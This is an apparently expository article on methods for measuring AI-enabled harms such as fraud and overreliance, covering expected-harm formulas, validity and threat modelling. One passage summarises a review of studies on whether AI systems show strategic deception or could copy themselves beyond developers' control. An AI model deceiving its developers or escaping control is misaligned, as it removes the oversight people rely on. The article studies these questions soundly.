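# Measuring real-world AI harms by combining social science with technical evaluation

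## What it means to measure the risk of harm from AI

Measuring the risk of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much damage AI systems do, or are likely to do, to people, organisations and society, and how much of that damage would have happened without them. Developers routinely test what their models can do, but they know far less about what happens when millions of people, including a few criminals, use them. Researchers at universities, companies and government institutes have therefore begun to combine technical tests with social science methods, such as experiments with human participants.

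Fraud is a good first case because it existed long before AI and its costs are counted in money. The question is how much language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have increased it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives an apparent answer. Of about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 22,364 involved AI. Those complainants lost $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year.

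That number may be far too low, since many victims cannot tell whether a machine wrote to them. Investment scams with a reported AI element cost $632 million, out of $8.6 billion for all investment scams. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that victims overlook AI, though some of those scams may not have involved any. The number may also be too high, because a criminal who used a chatbot might have stolen the same money without one. The trend in losses doesn't show how much AI added. The FBI did not record AI involvement before 2025, and total losses had already risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for only a month. They then grew more slowly, taking three years to double again. Correcting for unreported crime doesn't show AI's effect either. The Consumer Federation of America, in an estimate that appears in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated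 $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), put the true cost for 2025 at $148.2 billion and the AI-enabled part at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share of the losses is about the same.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, does not by itself measure the risk of harm. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of this general kind. AISI staff and government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes such as embezzlement, gave many rewordings of them to a range of models, and had a language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers is useful evidence of weak refusal training, but the test does not measure how many criminals would ask, whether the answers improve on what a search engine gives them, how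 many targets would fall for the resulting scheme, or what they would lose. AISI also notes that the test covers only text, allows a single exchange, and measures only whether the model complies.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and uplift

Suppose a criminal poses as a bank's fraud department and persuades a customer to move savings into a "safe" account. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, here a language model that can carry on that conversation convincingly. The model's *capability* is what it can do on a defined task, such as writing messages that fraud investigators cannot tell from the bank's own. *Exposure* is contact between the hazard and the people it could hurt, which here means how many customers receive such messages and how often. *Harm* is actual damage, such as the emptied account and its consequences. *Risk* combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. *Uplift* is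 the change in people's performance that access to AI causes, compared with a stated alternative. In the bank scam, it is how much better the criminal does with the model than with web search and a stolen script.

One of these quantities can be high while another is low. A very capable model that only a company's own staff can use is a hazard with almost no exposure. A mediocre model that every scammer can use could carry more risk. A gang that already employs fluent writers may gain little from a model that would greatly improve a beginner's work.

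Fields define "hazard" differently. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) follows safety engineers in defining it as a condition in which some property of a system has left its expected range and so could lead to harm. That definition fits malfunctions well but misuse less well, because a model that writes a good scam message may be working exactly as its designers intended. The broader sense, a source of possible harm, is therefore more useful here.

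### The expected-harm formula

For a harm that comes about through separate attempts, the expected amount of it in a year is

$$H = N \times p \times L$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the average loss per success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the world with AI (subscript 1) and the world without it (subscript 0):

$$\Delta H = N_1 p_1 L_1 - N_0 p_0 L_0$$

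*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses this calculation for each pathway, or route by which an AI system could lead to harm, and then adds up the results. If scammers switch from fake lottery emails to cloned voices, for example, losses fall on one pathway as they rise on the other, so an analyst who counted only the cloned voices would overstate the harm.

AI can change any of the three terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) names these changes: "volume uplift" when attackers can launch more attacks, "efficacy uplift" when each attack is more likely to work, and "target uplift" when attackers can go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. It also splits *N* into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. This split is useful because AI might draw in new criminals without leading existing ones to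 attack more often.

Because the terms multiply, evidence about only one of them is a poor guide to the change in expected harm. If AI multiplies attempts by *a*, the success rate by *b* and the loss by *c*, expected harm becomes *abc* times what it was. Sending many more scam messages raises *a*, but it may also make customers distrust anything from their bank, which lowers *b*, so expected harm could rise or fall. The absolute increase is (*abc* − 1) times the original harm, so the same proportional increase adds much more harm where a crime is already common.

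Nobody can observe the world without AI, so *N*₀, *p*₀ and *L*₀ are always estimates. Researchers usually estimate them for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gets harder as such attackers become rare. They must also decide whether to remove AI from defenders in the comparison. For example, if a bank uses AI to catch fraud, removing AI from the criminals alone measures something different from removing it from both sides.

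The formula has other limitations. Money is a poor unit when the same loss ruins one household and only annoys another. *Impact of Fraud on Financial Inclusion* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that a quarter of UK adults have low financial resilience and that the burden of fraud falls disproportionately on the least resilient. Some harms also have no attacker. For emotional dependence on a chatbot, *N* has to become the number of people exposed, *p* the chance that one of them becomes dependent, and *L* the damage to that person's life. A rare event, such as a market crash set off by AI trading agents, could outweigh everything else in the sum, and an annual average would be a poor guide to it.

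### Four methods and the terms they inform

A *threat model* is a description of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, against whom and with what resources. Researchers use it to decide which pathways to include in the sum, and to get a first idea of *N* by identifying who has both the motive and the means. AISI builds its models of criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and with law enforcement and national security partners.

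*Capability elicitation* mainly helps estimate *p*. Models often do worse in a casual test than they could, so evaluators try to bring out their best performance with better prompts, software tools, more computing or further training. For the bank scam, this would show how well the model can do its part at its best. It can also help estimate *N*, because an extra attempt costs almost nothing if the model can run the whole conversation without a human operator.

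In a *usage experiment*, researchers assign some people to work with an AI system and others to work without it or with a different version, then compare the results. This is the most direct way to estimate the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀. AISI's agenda includes studies that would compare how well less sophisticated actors complete cyber tasks with AI models and with the internet alone. When the user is the person at risk, researchers can use the same design to track beliefs or well-being instead of task success, which helps them estimate *L*.

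*Web data* are records from public online sources, such as forum posts, software registries and incident reports. They help estimate *N* and *L*, and older records help estimate the baseline. Unlike the other three methods, web data can capture harm that has already happened, but they seldom show what would have happened otherwise. Usage logs, which are AI companies' records of real conversations, could help measure *N* more directly, but outsiders can see them only with a company's cooperation.

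Estimating *N* requires evidence of how much criminals use AI, as well as evidence of what AI can do. Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, is an example. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) reports that AI-written phishing appeared to satisfy several conditions for adoption: it cut costs, worked at scale, required little skill and might slip past spam filters. Adoption had nevertheless lagged behind capability as of early 2025, although the FBI's 2025 complaints show that criminals do now use AI. The paper offers two explanations for the lag: writing the email may never have been the expensive part of the crime, or the studies may have tested for something attackers did not much want.

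### From sociotechnical evaluation to AISI's programme

The idea that a technology's effects depend on the people around it is much older than language models. According to *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth coined the term "socio-technical systems" in 1951 to describe how workers interact with the technology they use. Safety engineers later reached a similar view, finding that checking each component separately can't establish that a complex system is safe, because accidents can come from interactions between components.

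In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three layers: the system's capability, its interaction with users, and its impact on society, the economy and the environment. They judged capability tests critical but insufficient. In their example of misinformation, a test of the model can show how often it produces falsehoods, but it takes studies of people to find out whether anyone believes them, because that depends on who reads them, in what setting and with what labels attached. Whether public trust suffers depends on such things as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

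Hardly anyone was working at the second and third layers. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most examined the model in isolation. Fewer than 6% took account of how people interact with the system, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Rismani and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in 791 measures of adherence to ethical principles, of which 57% assessed the model and 25% assessed the interaction between users and output. Both reviews cover work only up to around the start of 2024, so they describe the field's starting point rather than its current state.

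The comparison with a world without AI developed separately. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, recommends that analysts first specify the threat, then the existing risk and defences, and then the "marginal risk" that the models add. This marginal risk is the Δ in the formula.

*Navigating the uncharted*, a July 24, 2025 statement from AISI's Societal Resilience Team, covers both lines of work. The team monitors how people and organisations deploy advanced AI and advises the UK government on the risks. It said it was building "bespoke methodologies for risk analysis and measurement", including threat modelling and capability elicitation, data scraping, and experiments on AI usage. Three weeks earlier, AISI had published a companion post on tracking criminal misuse.

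The team chose four priority areas. The first, critical overreliance, is the danger that energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for decisions that are unsafe to delegate to it. The second is emotional dependence on AI companions and other human-like systems, with young and vulnerable people most at risk. The third is fraud and crime. The fourth is financial system instability, because the interconnected decisions of AI agents could make markets more volatile or cause a crash.

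To be included in the four areas, a risk had to come from current or near-term systems, be capable of serious harm, and be one the team believed it could track, monitor and mitigate. The last condition is sensible for a small team with a practical job, but it favours harms that leave traces. AISI is also interested in monitoring effects on the labour market and on public information, and their exclusion from the four areas is not evidence that these risks are smaller.

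Layering approaches in this way has since become standard advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommends using several approaches together. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting from the review's list.

### When a purpose-built method is worth its cost

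A study designed for one harm takes longer than a benchmark, and its results are harder to compare with anyone else's. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, who criticize static benchmarks, concede that case-by-case methods rarely scale. But standard tests have also become expensive. In 2022, running HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even with two companies waiving their charges. The open models required 20,000 hours of processor time.

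A standard benchmark is enough when the question is only about the model's output, such as whether a new version refuses criminal requests as reliably as the last one. According to Schwartz and colleagues, benchmarking can show how often a system answers accurately, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires evaluating their actual use. If a benchmark shows that a model fails at a step the pathway to harm requires, even after a serious attempt at elicitation, a costly experiment with users can probably wait.

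The case for building a new test is strongest when a decision depends on attackers' behaviour or victims' losses and no existing test resembles the harm. Rauh and colleagues describe how borrowing the nearest available test can leave some harms unmeasured. Researchers built two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, to study how language software works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used them as tests of social bias in general, and their narrow focus on the association of gender with occupation then spread to tests of image generators. The scores looked reassuring, but they did not cover bias over age, religion or disability.

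*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a middle course by treating benchmark scores as indicators. Experts estimate what a given score implies for each factor in a risk model, and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the total. When a new AI model appears, its benchmark scores can be used to update the risk estimate without repeating the full analysis. The estimate depends on the experts' judgement of what a score means outside the test, which is a question about the validity of the measurement.

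## What makes a risk measurement valid

A measurement is valid to the degree that evidence supports the conclusion people draw from it, so one number can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A model's success at writing convincing scam messages, for example, is good evidence of what it can do, but a conclusion that fraud losses will rise needs further assumptions, such as that criminals will use the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

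$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where the measurement *M* and the assumptions *A* together imply the inference *I*. To validate a measurement, on this account, researchers state the inference, list the assumptions, look for evidence for and against each one, and then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports.

### From a broad idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) adapts a four-level framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, with the observable signs (indicators) that researchers will record and a rule for combining them. The *measurement instrument* is the set of procedures and materials that produces numbers, such as a questionnaire,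 a scoring rule or a software classifier. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

Overreliance on AI advice illustrates the levels well because people disagree about what it is. As a background concept, it covers a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, a programmer who accepts insecure code, and a person who lets a chatbot settle a question about their marriage. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe what these cases share as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. They distinguish this from trust, which is an attitude, since people may rely on a system they distrust to save time, and from dependence, which is a longer-term pattern of substituting the system for one's own judgement.

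A systematised concept has to leave much of this out. Under one candidate definition, a person overrelies when they accept AI advice that is wrong. The indicators are whether the advice was wrong and whether the person's final answer matched it. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept. This definition doesn't cover advice with no agreed right answer, so it excludes the marriage question.

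Researchers usually measure reliance on AI advice with a two-step test in which participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. They need questions with known answers, advice that is wrong at a known rate, and a scoring rule. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a sequence of this kind, 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Few people write down their own answer before consulting a chatbot, so the test differs from ordinary use.

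The test produces a measurement for each decision and then an overall rate. The meaning of that rate depends on where the participants and the advice came from. Wallach and colleagues point out that typical use and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave produce different populations of outputs, so a rate found in one may not hold in the other.

Keeping the levels apart lets researchers with conflicting results find out whether they disagree about the concept or only about how to measure it. It also lets people who can't read code, such as fraud victims, argue about the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, defined a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether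 a true generalisation about a group counted.

*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmark articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

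Researchers can start measuring a risk before they have a final definition of it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues give the example of temperature. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, which led to better instruments, and calibrating those led to a better understanding of temperature.

### Two definitions of overreliance, two rates

Suppose 100 bank customers each judge whether a message is a scam, see an incorrect verdict from a chatbot, and then judge again.

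| First judgement | Customers | Still or newly wrong after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong | 40 | 36 |

On the broad definition above, 51 of 100 customers overrelied because they finished with the chatbot's wrong answer. A narrower definition counts only people who were right until the advice changed their minds, which gives a rate of 15 out of 60, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis call these the "traditional" and "appropriateness" views. Of their 22 studies, ten took the traditional view, ten took the appropriateness view, and two used a third scheme that classifies cases by whether the AI's influence helped or hurt.

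The narrow rate is the complement of a standard quantity, relative self-reliance (RSR), whose formula appears in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right at first, kept the right answer}}{\text{right at first, kept the right answer} + \text{right at first, switched to the AI's wrong one}}$$

Here it is 45/60, or 75%.

Both definitions are reasonable, but each has a weakness. The broad one includes 36 customers who might have made the same mistake alone, so it overstates the chatbot's effect. The narrow one comes closer to a comparison with a world without AI, but it misses false reassurance. A customer who wrongly thought the message was genuine, but had enough doubt to phone the bank, might not phone once the chatbot has agreed. Researchers could detect this only by comparing these customers with others who got no advice.

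Published figures also differ in their denominators. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong in 25% of trials, and participants overrode its wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials. They therefore followed wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials, or 61% of the trials in which the AI was wrong. The 15.3% figure would rise if the AI made more mistakes, even if people treated wrong advice exactly as before. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, counts only cases where people had been right at first, and reports that the AI misled them in 1.7% of those cases. Comparing 1.7% with 61% doesn't show that the question-answering teams were far harder to fool, because the studies differ in definition, denominator and task.

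Overreliance is harder to define in conversation, because a chatbot may argue for both sides, or be right about the facts and wrong about what to do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging by outcomes, so that people overrely when they rely on the model and don't get the result they wanted. This works where there is no known correct answer, but it would also count a customer as overreliant if they followed sound advice and lost money anyway.

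### Construct, internal, external and statistical conclusion validity

A study can go wrong in parts other than its definition and instrument. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard division of validity into four types, taken from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. For example, if graders reward length, a chatbot can raise people's essay scores without improving their writing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the two main threats to construct validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick named. A test may leave out part of the concept, or its scores may depend on something outside the concept.

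*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the treatment caused the difference observed. If careless customers are more likely to consult chatbots, heavier losses among chatbot users don't show that the chatbots caused them. Random assignment deals with this problem, but a trial's validity can still be weakened if, for example, members of the no-AI group secretly use AI.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, models and times. Results from a study of students judging invented emails with a 2024 model may not hold for pensioners dealing with a live caller and a current model. Researchers often call the part of external validity that concerns real-world settings *ecological validity*.

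*Statistical conclusion validity* is how well the data justify a claim that an effect exists and is of a certain size. With 12 customers in each group, one extra victim changes a group's loss rate by about eight percentage points, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial guidelines call for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. Much of the field falls far short of this standard, since only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

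A risk measurement with low validity is weak evidence, which is easy to mistake for evidence of low risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of whether AI systems have properties, such as strategic deception, that could put them beyond their developers' control. Three raters scored each study on construct, content and external validity. No study reached high external validity, and the overall verdict was "weakly plausible". This verdict describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Better evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher can't release a system to see whether it copies itself across the internet. If regulators demanded equally realistic evidence for every risk, they would tend to neglect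 those that are too dangerous to test realistically. Uuk and colleagues therefore want the standard of evidence to vary with the type of risk, which is sensible, although it gives weak studies more influence.

### Checking a measure without a right answer

Researchers check a new test of overreliance indirectly, because nobody has a list of people's true overreliance scores to compare it with. Wallach and colleagues describe seven such checks, and the examples here apply them to AI and fraud.

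| Check | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the measure looks reasonable | A fraud investigator reads the test messages and finds that none resembles a current scam. |
| Content validity | Whether it covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else | A test made of yes/no questions leaves out people who hand a whole decision to a chatbot. |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with established measures of the same or a similar concept | People with high overreliance scores also miss more of the errors that researchers plant in a chatbot's report. |
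| Discriminant validity | Whether it differs from measures of different concepts | Overreliance scores that closely track skill at spotting scams without AI are probably measuring skill. |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it reproduces something already known about the concept | Researchers know that an extra checking step reduces overreliance in a task, and the new measure shows the drop. |
| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts a related outcome outside the test | High scorers later send more money on the strength of wrong chatbot advice. |
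| Consequential validity | Whether using the measure has acceptable effects | A company that trains its chatbot to lower the score ends up with users who ignore good warnings. |

The broad overreliance rate has weak discriminant validity. In the bank example, 36 of the 51 customers it counts were wrong before they saw any advice, so a group worse at spotting scams would get a higher rate even if the chatbot never changed anyone's mind.

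*Reliability*, unlike all of these, is the consistency of a measure when researchers repeat it or change details that shouldn't matter. A measure with low reliability can't be very valid, because much of each score is noise. But reliability doesn't guarantee validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover.

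*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can do well on one check of reliability or validity and badly on another. The researchers gave 17 language models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. Reliability was moderate. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Scores on related tests correlated as expected from theory, which is evidence of convergent validity. But the scores did not match behaviour in practical tasks. Models with more sexist or racist scores tended to show less of that bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

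A mismatch between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong, and the practical tasks may be part of the problem. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also finds that questionnaires are a poor guide to what models do, but notes that the behavioural tasks in such studies, including this one, often lack independent validation.

### Is AI evaluation a social science problem?

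Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers should learn from how social scientists measure abstract concepts. Many of the things people want to know about AI systems are abstract and contested, and researchers have to infer them because they cannot observe them directly. Social scientists have measured such concepts, including ideology and democracy, for more than fifty years and have developed methods for doing so.

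The first two premises are not true of everything worth measuring. Whether a program runs is neither contested nor hidden, and anyone can find out by running it. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify a wider class of questions that need little measurement theory. For example, researchers can estimate how often a model will misread handwritten digits from its error rate on a sample. By the law of large numbers, that rate will be close to the true one if the sample is large, its items are independent draws from the same source as future cases, and the model has not trained on them.

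*Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) reports interviews with 12 practitioners who measure how AI systems demean or stereotype social groups. Four felt they needed specific quality assurances and suggested that software testing might be a better way to get them. But 11 described validity problems with publicly available measures, including mislabelled data and conflicting definitions. Nine thought that measuring these harms took more and different information than measuring other harms, such as privacy violations.

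Observable facts can also be contested. Wallach and colleagues discuss regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. A computer can compare two texts, but someone has to decide whether regurgitation requires 30 matching tokens (words or parts of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts. Similarly, money lost to fraud can be counted, but measuring losses from "AI-enabled fraud" requires a definition of that term. Checking whether a program runs is simpler, but a program that runs may still be insecure, so the check supports a conclusion about harm only with further assumptions.

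The argument for using social science to measure AI risks is strong for overreliance, emotional dependence and demeaning language, because people disagree about what should count as each, and the answer affects who gets protection. It is much weaker for error rates and whether code works. A risk doesn't need social science just because it can't be observed directly, since temperature can't be either and physicists learned to measure it.

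The third premise is more doubtful than it looks. Large replication projects in psychology reproduced fewer than half of the published findings they tested, according to the trial guidelines. Researchers who study reliance already use social science methods but still haven't agreed on a definition of it. Wallach and colleagues say their framework won't solve every problem, and they support it with worked examples but don't compare evaluations made with and without it. A fair reply is that social scientists found the replication failures by checking one another's work, and that AI evaluation needs the same habit. The framework also takes little effort to try, since it mostly requires people to write down what they mean.

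*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends applying psychologists' formal measurement models to benchmark results. Psychologists get useful estimates from noisy questions by modelling how each answer relates to an underlying trait, and the same approach might work with many imperfect benchmarks. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a flaw they all share.

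The tests themselves are harder to borrow. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. To compare two groups on a test, researchers need *measurement invariance*:

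$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here *X* is the set of answers, *ξ* the level of the underlying trait, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of answers. The equation means that respondents with the same level of the trait answer the same way regardless of group. Researchers cannot assume this holds when the groups are people and models. Personality tests, for instance, mix statements that indicate a trait with statements that indicate its opposite. A model that agrees with all of them gets a middling score, which looks like the human average but reflects only the model's tendency to agree.

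This is a serious objection to reusing human tests, but not to the framework, and Wallach and colleagues give the same warning. It also matters less when the people being measured are users, because a well-being questionnaire designed for people is still being used on people. But AI can still distort the results. If participants can paste a chatbot's answer into a skills test, their scores will rise whether or not they have learned anything.

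A different objection is that a decision may need only a prediction. A bank deciding which customers to warn could use any score that identifies those likely to act on bad advice, even if people disagree about what overreliance is. This seems right when the situation is stable and there is a single, well-defined outcome. But the bank still has to choose the outcome, and "acts on bad advice" raises the same question as before about customers who would have been wrong anyway. A factor can also predict losses without causing them. If older customers lose more because criminals target them, their high scores don't show that a lesson in questioning chatbots would help them.

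Prediction also requires future cases to resemble past ones, and in fraud they often don't, because companies replace their models and criminals change their methods once a defence works. A bank that knows only that its score predicted past losses has to wait for new losses to find out whether the score is still accurate. Knowing what the score measures would at least let the bank judge which changes are likely to make it less accurate.

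## Threat modelling and the steps from an AI system to a harm

A bank that wants to know whether a new AI model will increase its customers' fraud losses needs a threat model that describes who would commit the fraud, by which steps, against whom, with what resources and past what obstacles. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the term has an older meaning in cybersecurity, where a threat model describes how someone might attack a computer system. In AI risk management, it often describes how an AI system might harm society.

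A threat model describes what all attacks of one kind, such as AI-assisted bank impersonation, have in common. A risk register might list that kind of attack without explaining how it happens. A scenario tells one imagined story, such as a gang emptying a particular pensioner's account. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome by some date, such as these scams costing customers more next year than this year. A threat model doesn't need to include probabilities, but forecasters can use one to estimate theirs.

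### What a threat model contains

| Part | In the bank scam |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small gang that already runs phone scams for money |
| Resources | Stolen customer data, internet phone numbers, accounts to receive the money, a chatbot subscription |
| Target | Customers of one bank who have savings and can move them online |
| Steps | Reach the customer, win their trust, get them to pay, move the money on |
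| Existing barriers | Call screening, customers' suspicion, the bank's payment checks, the freezing of suspect accounts |
| Where AI could change a step | A model could hold many convincing conversations at once, but might do little to help the gang find accounts to receive the money |

Vague entries make a threat model hard to use. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal gang was to succeed at one step of an attack. The experts wanted to know what defences to assume, how well the gang could use a language model, and how long it had. Without that information, two experts could give different estimates because they were imagining different scenarios.

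### Crime scripts, attack trees and evidence from cases

Criminologists break a crime into steps by writing a *crime script*, which sets out what an offender does before, during and after the crime. Derek Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). In cognitive science, a script is a familiar routine, such as ordering and paying in a restaurant. Criminologists use crime scripts mainly for prevention, because each step suggests a way to interrupt the crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces Cornish's script for car theft with countermeasures. The thief rejects cars with alarms, breaks the ignition lock, drives out of the car park and later abandons the car. The countermeasures include immobilisers, barriers at the exit and tracking devices.

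Researchers have since written crime scripts for scams. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides such crimes into six stages, from planning to scaling. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) applies the method to scammers' own words. It assumes that a given type of scam, such as impersonating a prosecutor, follows a consistent pattern. That assumption may become less reliable if AI lets scammers improvise a different conversation with each victim.

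A script usually follows one main route, while an *attack tree*, a tool from computer security, shows the alternatives. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways to reach it branch out below. To take money from an account, a criminal might log in as the customer *or* persuade the customer to transfer it. Logging in might require the password *and* a code sent to the customer's phone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds a third kind of branch, "choice", for cases where several methods would work but the attacker can try only one.

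Full attack trees quickly become unmanageable. That study avoided building one for a typical company network because no single network is typical, data on particular set-ups are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. It instead used MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed hacking methods grouped under 14 attacker objectives, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. This kept the number of estimates manageable, but each of the study's models follows only one path.

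A script or tree has to be built from evidence about real crimes. Incident databases are a natural starting point, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract attention over those that are most likely or most severe. Records also often omit AI's role. Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Investigators know how cases unfolded, offenders know which attempts failed and what they cost, and victims know what persuaded them. But investigators see mainly reported crimes, offenders may lie, and victims may never learn how the scam worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes another source, exercises in which specialists act as criminals using AI models. These can reveal methods that do not yet appear in case files.

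### Harms without an attacker

Overreliance on a chatbot can harm people without anyone intending it. Because such harms involve no attacker whose motives and resources researchers can describe, researchers need a *causal pathway*, a chain of conditions and events that ends in damage. In false reassurance, for example, a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a message is genuine, and the customer pays without phoning the bank. Researchers can study each link in the chain, for instance by varying how confident the chatbot sounds or how long the bank keeps callers waiting.

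Analysts can trace the pathway to a harm forwards from a property of the AI system or backwards from the harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues describe a backward method, the fishbone diagram, in which an analyst writes the harmful event at the fish's head and its possible causes along the bones. The method is poorly suited to causes that reinforce one another. Overreliance may be an example, since someone who always asks a chatbot gets less practice at judging alone and so has more reason to ask next time.

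Many risk modellers use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Standard versions can't represent feedback loops directly, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A modeller can add a separate copy of each variable for each period, so that reliance in January affects skill in February, but this requires many more estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but does not claim to cover harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

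Prevention also differs, because a scammer will look for a way around a new payment check, whereas nobody is trying to defeat a warning that a chatbot may be wrong. Hurried users may still ignore the warning.

### Multiplying the steps

A quantitative risk model assigns numbers to a pathway. Engineers developed the approach for systems such as nuclear power stations. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used *fault trees*, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and *event trees*, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes.

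Suppose that the bank scam has three steps. The customer answers the call (a chance of 0.5), agrees to move the money (0.2), and completes the payment despite the bank's warnings (0.1). The chance that an attempt succeeds is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%. If a language model writes a more persuasive script and raises the chance of agreement from 0.2 to 0.6, the success rate becomes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3%. Even a script that persuaded everyone who answered would raise it only to 5%, because half the customers would still not answer and the bank's warnings would still stop most payments.

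This calculation is correct only if each probability applies to the attempts that have got that far:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2)$$

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are success at the three steps, and the vertical bar means "given". An analyst who instead multiplies the average success rates of the steps assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose that half of all attempts come from skilled gangs, with chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and half from beginners, with chances of 0.2, 0 and 0. The averages are still 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. But the skilled gangs succeed 6.4% of the time and the beginners never do, so the overall rate is 3.2%. Multiplying the averages gives 1%, an error as large as the effect of the AI.

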